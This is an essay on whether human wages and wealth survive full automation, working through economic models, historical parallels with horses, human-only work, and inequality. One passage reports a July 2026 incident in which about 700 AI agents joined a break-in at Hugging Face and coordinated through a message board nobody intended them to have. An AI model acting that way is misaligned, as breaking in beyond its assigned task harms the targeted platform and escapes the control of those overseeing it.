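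| Units of machines (K) | Y = (√K + √L)² | Y = K + L | Y = √(K + L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 11 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1 | 0.005 |

Wages can rise sharply even under full automation. In the first formula, machines can produce everything without people, but each still makes the other slightly more productive, and doubling both doubles output. The worker's wage rises from 2 to 101 while the labour share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent.

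In the second formula, machines are perfect substitutes for people. Adding machines doesn't affect the wage, which changes only if technology makes human work itself more productive. The third formula adds crowding, so doubling both inputs raises output by only 41 percent, and the wage collapses. Barnett replied to Trammell that these were almost exactly the conditions he had described. They disagree mainly about how likely those conditions are.

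Trammell thinks many people overlook crowding when they ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Their reasoning works for a single industry, since adding many robot plumbers makes plumbing cheap. If robots enter every industry in large numbers and nothing else is scarce, a kilowatt-hour can produce as much as a person's labour, so electricity becomes expensive. The owners of power plants get rich, but the person earns what they did before. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants with the same skills as the local population, who leave wages unchanged once there is enough capital for everyone.

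Natural resources take so little of today's income that Trammell considers crowding weak at present and accepts constant returns as a reasonable approximation near current conditions. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by 71 percent. He chose diminishing returns to keep growth steady, but returns in his model diminish much more strongly than a resource share of 5 percent would suggest.

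Wages can fall without crowding, though, because capital can move away from the tools that people use. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with factories that need only robots and workshops where people use equipment. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so when robots improve, workshop owners keep only the equipment that earns as much as a robot factory would. Each person then has less equipment to work with, which lowers wages. If equipment has an exponent of one third in the workshops' production function, making robots four times as productive halves wages. To prevent a fall, human productivity in the workshops would have to grow at least half as fast as robot productivity.

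Another of their models, based partly on Hanson's paper, has a similar result for robots that can take any human job: wages fall if robots get cheaper quickly enough relative to general technological progress. If the exponent is again a third and the cost of robots halves every two years, general technology would have to improve by nearly 12 percent a year to keep wages from falling. Hanson's result therefore still holds under constant returns, provided machine workers keep getting cheaper much faster than the equipment they use.

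Rising interest rates are a serious problem for the optimistic theorems about wages. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) describes one such theorem, in which average wages should rise if new technology makes investment goods cheaper relative to consumer goods. With constant returns and an unchanged interest rate, an employer who pays less for machines has more left to pay workers. But if robots are so profitable that interest rates rise, the tools people use become more expensive to finance, and wages are no longer guaranteed to rise.

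Restrepo gives another reason to expect that total wages won't fall below their level before automation. If they did, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, which would be more than they added outside it. An efficient economy would already have made that change, so total wages can't fall below that level. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone needs land or anything else that the machine economy also uses. In that case, wages and land rents combined would still rise, but that would be little help to workers who rent.

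A rise in total wages also doesn't protect every worker. Trammell gives an example with two kinds of labour in which automation helps only the kind that machines can't perfectly replace, and he notes that automation could lower the pay of almost everyone.

Evidence about present conditions is more encouraging. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimated the labour share that would maximize wages in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. The actual share was above that level in all twelve, which implies that more automation would raise wages even as labour's share fell. They attribute 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to a falling labour share. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI also raises wages under the conditions that best match the data, but wages fall if AI can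 replace labour perfectly. The gains so far are therefore a poor guide to full automation. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), whether labour income stays above zero near full automation depends on whether displacement happens faster than other forces raise the value of the remaining human work.

The objection that AI is capital is therefore right about the past and probably about the next few years, but it doesn't show what happens once machines can do every job.

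In these models, output that doesn't go to wages goes to the owners of machines and land, who spend it or build more machines. This answers a second complaint that usually accompanies the first, that an economy full of goods nobody can afford makes no sense. The complaint is a good reason to doubt that everyone would be poor, but not a reason to think an hour of human work would be worth much. Barnett says he is writing about wages and doesn't expect people to starve, because they could live on investments, welfare or charity. But a person with no property, in a country without welfare, could go hungry even in a very rich economy.

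### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief suggested in 1966 that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. According to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026), the number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

Wages in Hanson's model rise and then fall as machines improve, as the employment of horses did. For most of the nineteenth century, machines increased demand for horses. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade, cutting the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains needed horses to carry goods to and from the stations, and the number working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.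 Then the combustion engine took over nearly all of their work.

Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but tractors still replaced horses, perhaps because stables, vets and the farmer's time cost as much as ever. People could have the same problem if AI made most goods cheap but left housing expensive.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), who writes the blog Maximum Progress, argues in *What About The Horses?* that engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, whereas AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and barely ahead at others. People can specialize where the gap is smallest. They can also learn to operate new machines, such as tractors, which horses couldn't. Both differences give people more time than horses had. But the gap also varies from task to task in Restrepo's model, where the cost of computing still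 limits every wage once chips are abundant. Tabarrok allows that wages could fall if the prices of the things people make fell faster than people learned to make more of them.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people also have money to spend and, at least for now, own the machines. They can choose to spend what they save on other people's work. Economic Forces points out that human labour would lose all its value only if no purchase involved a human at any stage. That is a good argument that wages won't fall to zero, but Barnett predicts only that they will be too low to live on. The jobs that horses kept, such as racing and pony rides, mostly require a horse.

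## Work that only humans can do

Racing kept some horses in work because tractors can't replace horses in a horse race. If buyers similarly insist that people do some kinds of work, human wages might never collapse. Hanson tested this in his growth paper by changing one number.

In his base model, machines take over the whole of labour's exponent of 0.25. In the variant, work that buyers will accept only from humans keeps 0.05, and machines take the other 0.20. With the 0.02 for ordinary computers, machines have 0.22, and output grows at

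(1 + 0.05 × 1.5 + 0.22 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.22) = 31 percent a year

Reserving some jobs for people slows the economy, which doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. But human wages rise by almost 30 percent a year, because the wage is 5 percent of output divided by the number of humans (0.05Y/H), and the number of humans grows by only 1.5 percent a year. After ten years, wages are 19 times their starting level, whereas in the base model they fall to one thirty-second of it.

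Such a small share can reverse the result because nobody can build more humans. In the base model, a person earns what a machine worker earns, and investors keep adding machine workers as they get cheaper. In the variant, a constant share of fast-growing output goes to a nearly fixed number of people. The size of that share affects how high wages are, but not whether they rise. If labour's share fell from 25 to 5 percent overnight, wages would drop by 80 percent and take about five and a half years to recover. If it fell to half a percent, wages would drop by 98 percent and take about nine years to recover.

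Hanson's formula assumes that the share of income spent on work only humans can do stays steady. Wages would still rise if that share halved every five years, but not if it halved every year. After ten years in this model, an hour of human work costs about 600 times as much relative to an hour of machine work as it did at the start, and buyers would have to keep spending a twentieth of their income on human work at that price.

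What happens to human wages depends on why people still have the work, and arguments about wages often fail to distinguish three reasons. Machines may be unable to do the work yet, as with repairing the pipes in an old house. The work may be a *bottleneck*, meaning that the rest of the economy can't grow without it, as with producing energy. Or buyers may want a human even though a machine could do the job, as with hearing a confession. *Human-only work* refers only to this last case.

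### Tasks machines can't do yet

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens to wages as machines automate increasingly difficult tasks. They divide jobs into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' facial expressions. They rank these tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially.

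Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine old tasks, replying to the common objection from economists that technology creates new jobs. For example, writing prompts for AI systems was a new occupation, but it combined the old tasks of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it.

In their model, the economy needs every task, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. Human labor therefore becomes more valuable as machines make the output of other tasks plentiful, until too few tasks are left to occupy people. The wages below come from a simple case of their formula with invented numbers, in which a machine does as much as a person at any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half.

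| Tasks automated | Wage with 9 machines per person | Wage with 99 machines per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 1 | 30 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

With nine machines per person, wages have lost all their gains by the time machines can do 90 percent of tasks. The remaining tenth doesn't provide enough work for everyone, so some people do automated tasks for what a machine earns, and competition brings everyone else's pay down to the same level. With 99 machines per person, wages don't fall this far until machines can do 99 percent of tasks. Wages therefore depend on whether investment adds machines fast enough to keep pace with automation, but once machines can do every task, no amount of investment helps.

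Whether wages keep rising or collapse depends on how many very hard tasks there are. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power lets machines take over half of the remaining tasks, a case Korinek and Suh call a thick tail. Some tasks are then always left for people, and wages can rise forever if investment keeps ahead of automation. If each tenfold increase lets machines take over a larger fraction than the last, the tail is thin, and wages eventually collapse even though people never run out of tasks. If there is a hardest task, machines reach it in finite time, and wages collapse however much people save.

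Korinek and Suh point out that human brains have finite computing power, so an endless tail seems unlikely for the work they do. A brain emulation could by definition do all of that work. But a long, finite tail could still support wages for decades. In one of their simulations, AI quickly automates a large block of work and wages collapse, then recover and grow with output once investment has caught up. In two others, machines can do all work within 20 years or within five, and wages collapse as that point approaches while the economy grows about ten times as fast as usual.

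"Collapse" here means a fall from a high level. In the table, wages return to what they were before any automation, which may be well above human subsistence. Wages are lower still in a version of the model with a fixed factor such as minerals, where output also stagnates.

### Coordination and jobs in 2026

One thing that machines can't yet do well is work together, and Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, argue that this helps to explain why the economy has changed so little. Their essay for the DeepMind Institute, part of Google DeepMind, draws on a model that they set out in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026). It separates *competence*, or skill at tasks, from *coordination*, or how well workers build on what their colleagues do. In their worked example, the most productive size for a firm is

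1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c measures coordination. Most of the people in the example score 0.75, which gives a firm of six. A score of 0.96 gives a firm of about 43. Above 1 there is no limit, and a single firm of AI agents can supply an entire large market.

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders and writers are bad at each other's work, so a mixed team is almost three times as productive per person as a team of only coders or only writers. AI agents that match the average person can't outperform the mixed teams, and all fourteen people keep their jobs. But the agents' added output lowers prices, which cuts the coders' and writers' pay by 30 percent and the coordinators' by 46 percent.

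Jobs can also disappear suddenly. In another version, AI skills stay the same while coordination improves. When coordination reaches about 0.85, firms of AI agents undercut firms of people, and all twelve specialists lose their work at once. A gradual improvement in AI could therefore barely affect employment for years and then affect it greatly.

Imas and colleagues say that these are scenarios, not forecasts. As evidence that agents coordinate badly, they cite a remark by Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. They also cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which about 700 agents joined in a break-in instead of doing their assigned work. The attack is weak evidence of poor coordination, because the agents had organized themselves through a message board that nobody had meant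 them to have.

In a note about the essay, Imas predicts that the effects of AI will probably appear in wages before employment. An investment firm's study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), is consistent with this. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. In the occupations that used Claude most, they found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable change in employment. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

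The decline was largest among the lowest earners, which makes another explanation possible. If low-paid workers got unusually large raises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, their pay growth might have slowed anyway.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates whose majors were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

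The largest figure comes from a Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026): the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the report lists AI as a possible cause.

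More than half of the 1.5 million is therefore growth that didn't happen, and its size depends on how long the old trend would have continued. The timing also counts against AI as the only cause, because the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could account for some of the early losses, and AI for more of the later ones, but the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

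This evidence doesn't show how much work would remain for humans under full automation. The 4.4 million new jobs include some that machines can't do yet and some for which customers want a person. Only the second group is relevant to Hanson's variant.

### Why bottlenecks don't stay human

Restrepo argues that a job is less safe if everything else depends on it, in his chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

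He calls work a *bottleneck* if output can grow without limit only if people or machines do more and more of that work, or an extra hour of it becomes ever more valuable. He suggests food, energy, science and national security as likely examples. Other work is *supplementary*, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it and without its price rising excessively. Arts and crafts, hospitality and academic economics may be like this.

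Suppose that people maintain all the power stations while machines do everything else. As the machines multiply, they produce more of everything except maintenance, so the price of maintenance rises. A machine could do the maintenance with some finite amount of computing, so at a high enough price somebody will use one. Scarcity raises the pay for any bottleneck work in this way, and the high pay leads people to automate it.

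People may also keep some supplementary work because so many of them are available to do it that their pay is too low to make automation worthwhile. Their wages stay positive but below the value of the computing power that would replace them. People who work alongside machines earn exactly that value, so they earn the most doing work that would take a machine the most computing. If an hour of someone's filing saves a minute of computing and an hour of their nursing saves ten hours, they would earn more as a nurse.

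Since each person's pay has this limit, labour's share of income depends on how people's total computing power compares with that of machines. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers in 2023 at about 10^21. By these figures, eight billion brains had at least 80,000 times the capacity of the machines. If machine capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Jason Li estimated for AI chips, machines would catch up 12 to 17 years after 2023. Wages could then make up at most half of income in a fully automated economy, and the limit would keep falling. Restrepo cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 operations a second, at which labour's share would be practically zero.

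### When buyers want a person

Restrepo's argument depends on the premise that a finite amount of computing can replace any human work. In Hanson's variant, this is false for a twentieth of the economy. The human service there is a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, because its price rises without limit as output grows, but no machine can relieve it. The two economists reach opposite conclusions about wages because they disagree about whether buyers would accept a machine's work in place of a human's.

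Restrepo defends his premise by arguing that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He asks who would insist on a human instead, or deny a sick child better treatment because a machine provided it.

This argument is persuasive where the customer wants a result, as most patients do, but less so where the customer also wants a human to do the work. More computing power makes a machine better at imitating a priest, but some congregations would still want a human. Korinek and Suh call jobs like this "nostalgic jobs" and include judges and lawmakers among them. They find that enough of these jobs can keep labour scarce and wages growing even when machines could do everything.

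A taste for human service will keep wages rising only if buyers spend more on it as they get richer. Hanson suggests that being served by a real person may confer status, and a high price can make a status good more desirable. But human service would compete with other status goods that machines can't make more of, such as old paintings and land in famous places. No one knows whether buyers would still choose human service over these if its relative price were 600 times as high.

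The average wage could also rise while most people's wages fell. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, an ever-smaller group of superstars earns ever-higher wages, and most of the workforce loses. Human-only work could turn out the same way if buyers wanted a famous singer but didn't care whether a person or a machine served the drinks.

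### Who would pay for it

According to Hanson, wages can keep rising only if capital owners care a great deal about being served by people. Customers who want human service must own enough to pay for it.

Suppose machines and land pay their owners 950 a year, humans own all of them, and humans spend a twentieth of their total income on one another's services. Human income is then 1,000, of which 50 is wages. If humans own only a tenth of the property, they receive 95 from it and 5 in wages. If they own none, they can still sell services to one another, but they get no money from the machine economy to buy the food it grows.

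Human-only work is a poor substitute for owning property because its wages depend on the customers' property income. In Hanson's variant, wages rise with total output because the customers' income does. If humans held a shrinking share of property, wages would grow more slowly than the economy, and if their property income stopped growing, wages would stop growing too. Wages also depend on which humans own the property, since a few very rich owners might save most of their income and spend much less than a twentieth of it on other people's work.

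A government could tax machine owners and hire human teachers and judges, but those wages would depend on its power to tax. Machines might also pay for human work. An emulation of someone who loved the theatre would presumably still love it, and might prefer human actors. But an agent that earns only its running cost can't afford a ticket, so the theatre would have to rely on the few machines that owned property.

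## Wealth without wages: how a share can shrink while its owners grow richer

People who own machines can live without wages as long as they keep the machines. Theft or political defeat could take that property away, but humans could fall behind even if it were perfectly secure. Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the first, the winners gradually acquire what the losers have, and the losers run out of resources and die out. In the second, the losers survive, perhaps without declining in number, but own a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth.

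He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because faster-growing agents would use space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better use. But later in the paper he allows that robots with property but no feelings could do more good than harm if they increased the total resources available. Whether a falling share is a loss therefore depends partly on how much there would have been to share without the machines.

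### Rich humans and poor humans

Hanson expected humans to become a rich but marginal lineage, which brought him close to agreement with Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist who is usually far more optimistic. After they talked in May 2011, Caplan (2011) reported that they both expected wages to fall to subsistence for people and robots. They also agreed that biological humans could live far above subsistence because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who argued that a growing population makes people richer.

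Their remaining disagreement was largely about whom to count as human. Hanson regards emulations as human descendants, so he says most future humans will be poor, while Caplan counts emulations as machines. If emulations are human, the human share could stay at 100 percent in a world where nearly everyone lives at subsistence. This section counts only biological people in the human share.

ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* offered a different slogan, plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, which is more accurate because a person without property would be in the same position as a robot.

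Bostrom describes a much poorer future in *Superintelligence*. Most humans might be idle rentiers who scrape by on savings or state subsidies, surrounded by medicine and virtual reality that they can't afford. Some might take drugs to stunt their growth and slow their metabolism to cut the cost of feeding themselves. He arrives at this future by no longer assuming that the human population stays constant. A family that has children faster than its capital grows will eventually be poor, however secure its property. A family that limits its numbers can grow richer per head, and one that spends its capital ends up with nothing. The rich and poor futures are both possible under the same laws, and could exist side by side.

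### The arithmetic of a falling share

Let r be the yearly return on human wealth, c the fraction of that wealth that people spend each year, and g the growth rate of all wealth. Human wealth grows at r − c, and the human share changes at

r − c − g

If people earn 30 percent a year on their wealth and spend 2 percent of it, their wealth grows at 28 percent a year. If total wealth grows at 30 percent, their share falls by 2 percent a year and halves in about 35 years. In that time their wealth doubles 14 times, to about 16,000 times its original size, while total wealth doubles 15 times.

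Faster economic growth can shrink the share much sooner. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that an economy of emulations might double every month. If a retired couple's savings doubled only every two months, after a year they would be 64 times as rich, but their share of the economy would have fallen to one sixty-fourth of what it was.

In this formula, a low savings rate reduces the human share only if some wealth already belongs to a non-human owner, such as an agent that owns itself or a company that no longer answers to human shareholders. If humans own everything, total wealth is human wealth, so g equals r − c and the share stays at 100 percent.

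How quickly the human share shrinks depends on how much wealth agents start with and how much faster it grows. Suppose agents own 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grows at 30 percent a year while human wealth grows at 28 percent. The ratio of human to agent wealth then falls by 2 percent a year, and agents catch up in about 230 years. By then human wealth would have grown by a factor of 10^28, so the economy would almost certainly reach physical limits first, and the gap in growth rates may never matter much. But if human wealth grew at only 10 percent a year, the gap could matter within a generation, because agents would catch up in 23 years, when people would be just ten times richer.

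People's need for food and housing wouldn't sustain the gap for long. Wealth that grows at 28 percent is 16 times as large after ten years, so a fixed cost of living that began at 2 percent of wealth would fall to about an eighth of 1 percent. To keep spending 2 percent, people would have to raise their living standards as fast as their wealth grew, as some surely would.

People's share could also shrink because they earn lower returns than machines do. Bostrom notes that an investor who is both skilled and wealthy can earn more than the market rate, which would favour machines that invest for themselves. He thinks this advantage would disappear if people could give their savings to a machine that served them faithfully and for free. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most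 of the capital and control of the political system but still lost its relative position, in many countries peacefully. Owning the old kind of capital did not give aristocrats an equal part of the new kind. The comparison is imperfect because the people who overtook them could offer skill and enterprise, whereas machines would provide both in a fully automated economy.

### When a smaller share becomes a smaller amount

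Growth can't continue at 30 percent forever, even if people settle other planets. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* points out that the volume of space settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and growth at any steady percentage rate eventually outpaces that.

Once total wealth stops growing, g is zero and the formula becomes r − c, which is also the growth rate of human wealth, so people who lose share also lose wealth. If assets pay 3 percent and people spend 5 percent of their wealth each year, both their share and their wealth halve every 35 years. If they spend 3 percent, both stay constant, but if their population grows by 1 percent a year, wealth per person still halves every 70 years. Bostrom's poor rentiers could appear this way, though it would take centuries of population growth, and birth rates in many rich countries are already too low to keep the population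 steady.

Relative decline can also cause hardship in a growing economy if people need something whose price rises as fast as total income. Suppose humans receive 1 percent of the world's income, and rent on land takes 5 percent. If they spent everything on land, they could rent a fifth of it. If their share dropped to 0.01 percent, they could rent only 0.2 percent, or about 37 square metres for each of eight billion people. That is far too little to feed anyone by ordinary farming, though they might be able to buy more computers and medicine than ever.

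People who own the land they live on and get their food from don't have this problem. One of Caplan's readers made this point about his optimistic forecast, adding that everyone else would face enormous rents.

Korinek built a model of this competition for resources. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines symmetrically. Both need resources to maintain themselves, both supply labour, and both multiply when they receive more than their upkeep. In a simple version, output is

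Y = T^α · (A_h·L_h + A_m·L_m)^(1−α)

where T is land or another fixed factor, L_h and L_m are the numbers of humans and machines, and A_h and A_m are their productivities. At low productivity, machines use resources that could have supported more people than the machines help to feed. Above a threshold, they produce more than their upkeep, and humans who own the land can live in larger numbers than they could without machines.

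Let α be one half, and suppose the land supports 100 people when there are no machines. Then suppose machines produce 100 times as much per unit of upkeep as people do. The number of people in the long run depends on how much of the land humans own:

| Human share of the land | People supported |
|---|---|
| All | 2,525 |
| A tenth | 478 |
| A hundredth | 50 |
| None | 0 |

If humans own all the land, machines receive only their upkeep. Korinek says these machines can be described either as human property or as "emancipated but broke". If machines own all the land, a person's wages cover about half a percent of what that person needs to survive. The economy continues without people because machines produce for other machines.

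Korinek's main result is that if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and population tend to zero, with three exceptions. People survive if they keep all the property, if machines have no use for the fixed factors that go into human goods, such as farmland, or if machines need something that only human labour can provide.

The table suggests a less strict condition. If humans own a hundredth of the land and machines become another ten times as productive, that land supports about 500 people instead of 50, because rents rise with output. People who keep enough land to feed themselves can always farm it, whatever the machines do elsewhere. Human numbers therefore fall to zero only if people keep losing land. A later version, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), lists advantages that could let machines acquire resources legally, including greater patience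 and higher productivity. If property is secure, then for people to keep losing land, machines would have to buy it, and some people would have to sell it and spend the money.

### Why accumulation has limited itself until now

The wealth of the most patient owners might also grow faster than that of all other humans. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They explain the difference by asking what an additional machine is worth when there are already many.

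A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer is less useful than the first two. As owners accumulate equipment, each piece earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who own the oases in a desert. Each gains by digging another well, but if they all dig, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

Robots that can work without people wouldn't lose their usefulness in this way. The table compares two invented economies. In the first, machines and workers are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of one half, so if workers become 10 percent more expensive relative to machines, firms use about 5 percent more machines per worker. In the second, the elasticity is 2, and the same change leads firms to use about 20 percent more. The owners' total income starts at 100 in both.

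| Machines per worker | Owners' income, elasticity ½ | Capital's share of all income | Owners' income, elasticity 2 | Capital's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| 9 | 36 | 10% | 600 | 75% |
| 81 | 5 | 1% | 4,500 | 90% |

The evidence so far favours the lower elasticity. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds no sign that capital easily replaces labour in the United States. They also argue that inventors work so hard to save labour because labour is the bottleneck. Full automation would remove that bottleneck, so past experience is little guide to what would follow.

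### How the most patient owners win

Once nearly all income comes from property, small differences in saving have large effects. If two families both earn 30 percent a year, but one spends 5 percent of its wealth each year and the other 1 percent, the thriftier family's wealth grows 4 percentage points faster. After a century, the ratio of its wealth to the other family's has grown 55-fold. In Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital*, this process ends with extremely patient owners holding the great majority of resources and the distribution no longer changing.

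He also asks why, if patience wins in the long run, owners who save almost everything don't already dominate the world economy.

Trammell and Patel give several reasons, most of which depend on human labour. Accumulating capital lowers its returns and raises wages. Young people save from their pay, and entrepreneurs without inherited money build new companies and take business from old ones. Heirs also squander fortunes.

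Wealth can't easily buy exceptional talent. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* compares Blue Origin with SpaceX. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion when he founded Blue Origin in 2000, and the company was much better funded than SpaceX for most of its history, but SpaceX still got far ahead. If anyone could rent equally good AI engineers, the advantage in talent would go to whoever could rent the most.

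Under full automation, reckless spending would be the main threat to a large fortune. A family that spent its money could never earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich people to protect their wealth from their own descendants, with trusts that pay out slowly and perhaps with AI trustees that can't reverse their decisions.

Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the wealth. Suppose an investment either doubles or loses 60 percent each year, with equal probability. On average it gains 20 percent, but an investor who puts everything into it typically loses a fifth of the money every two years, because one doubling doesn't make up for one loss. Someone who stakes a third of their wealth each year typically gains about 7 percent every two years. The Kelly rule, a formula for maximizing the long-run growth of wealth, recommends staking this fraction. Trammell and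 Patel expect people who invest roughly this way to eventually own almost everything, if everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments.

These predictions cover very long periods and assume that the same owners, or heirs with the same habits, stay in control throughout. The patient owners need not be human, so agents with property could prevail in the same way.

### Would accumulation stop by itself?

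In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly increase capital's share but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. He argues that people build more capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and persuade savers to wait. For capital income to dwarf wages completely, the return would have to stay above that level however much capital already existed.

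He thinks AI makes this level unusually high. If obsolescence and wear cut a chip's value by 30 percent a year and savers want another 3 percent, the chip has to earn 33 percent of its price every year. Suppose machines in the economy with an elasticity of 2 earn at least 25 percent of their price, however many there are. Machines earn more while they are scarce, so investors keep building until there are about ten per worker and the return has fallen to 33 percent. Capital's share is then 76 percent. Wages have doubled since there was one machine per worker, although labour's share has halved.

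That society would be very unequal, but work would still pay. Albrecht says that Trammell and Patel go from easy substitution to worthless labour without considering this outcome. He adds that labour could also lose its whole share if machines were perfect substitutes for people, in which case he expects work to become worthless however much capital there is. That isn't quite right, because with Y = K + L, the formula used earlier for perfect substitutes, the wage stays at 1 and labour's share approaches zero only as machines multiply, so accumulation is necessary in that case too.

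Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle to accumulation than it seems. If a chip loses a third of its value because new chips do the same work for a third less, each dollar invested the next year buys 50 percent more capacity. In Hanson's growth model, machines have to earn 85 percent of their price each year, far more than Albrecht's 33 percent, yet investors still expand the machine workforce by 80 percent a year because prices keep falling. If progress stopped, chips would still wear out but would no longer become obsolete. Albrecht suggests 5 percent a year for wear. If savers require a 3 percent return, machines would then have to earn only 8 percent of their price each year, so accumulation would continue at a return of 25 percent.

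Diminishing returns are a better objection. If factories eventually run short of land or energy, each extra robot will add less output, and investors will stop building them. But this wouldn't necessarily help workers, because the owners of land and energy would collect much of the income that robot owners lost. Natural resources take only a small share of income today, but Trammell and Patel presume that their share would approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. Labour would keep a substantial share only if people remained hard to replace in some kinds of work.

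### Inequality among humans

Average income can rise while many people remain poor. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. If wages disappeared and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

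But people own different mixes of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to building robots. Company shares would probably gain much more from automation. The wealthiest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the shares held by Americans and the bottom half own 1 percent, so the average household in the top 1 percent has about 2,700 times as much in shares as the average one in the bottom half. About 42 percent of Americans own no shares at all, and about a quarter have no wealth or are in debt.

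These figures are for a rich country. Poor countries have been catching up partly because imported machines make their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that if machines replaced those workers, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it already had. Minerals and oil would help some poor countries, but foreigners often own these resources, including about half of those in South Africa.

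Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* describes another way people could diverge, in which the richest enhance themselves until they are effectively a separate species. They then outbid everyone else for scarce resources and push most people below subsistence. If the enhanced still count as human, the human share doesn't fall.

Ordinary savers may also earn lower returns than the rich. Large investors can afford better advice, and they can buy into private companies, which aren't listed on a stock exchange. These companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. Their main example is AI startups, and they note that Americans couldn't buy shares in Elon Musk's xAI through an ordinary retirement account.

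A stock-market listing removes part of this barrier, because anyone with a brokerage account can then buy shares in the AI developer. AI companies need so much money for computing that selling shares to the public can be worth the trouble. When it is, the company has a reason to let small savers invest.

But people who buy shares when a company lists share only in its future growth, and may have missed most of the growth that enriched its founders and early investors. Suppose a developer is already worth $1.5 trillion when it lists. For a new shareholder to make a hundred times their money, the company would have to be worth $150 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Trammell and Patel also expect fewer companies to list if wealth becomes so concentrated that raising money from the public is no longer worth the cost.

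A listing also does not help people who have nothing to invest. Bostrom notes that even in Denmark and Sweden, 30 percent of people report negative wealth, many of them young and middle-class with student loans or credit card debt. Some will have pension rights that rise with the stock market. The rest would need gifts or public support. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that a very rich society might give its poorest members a luxurious life with a tiny amount of redistribution and some private charity. Their comfort would then depend on the decisions of much richer people.

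## Which agents selection would favour

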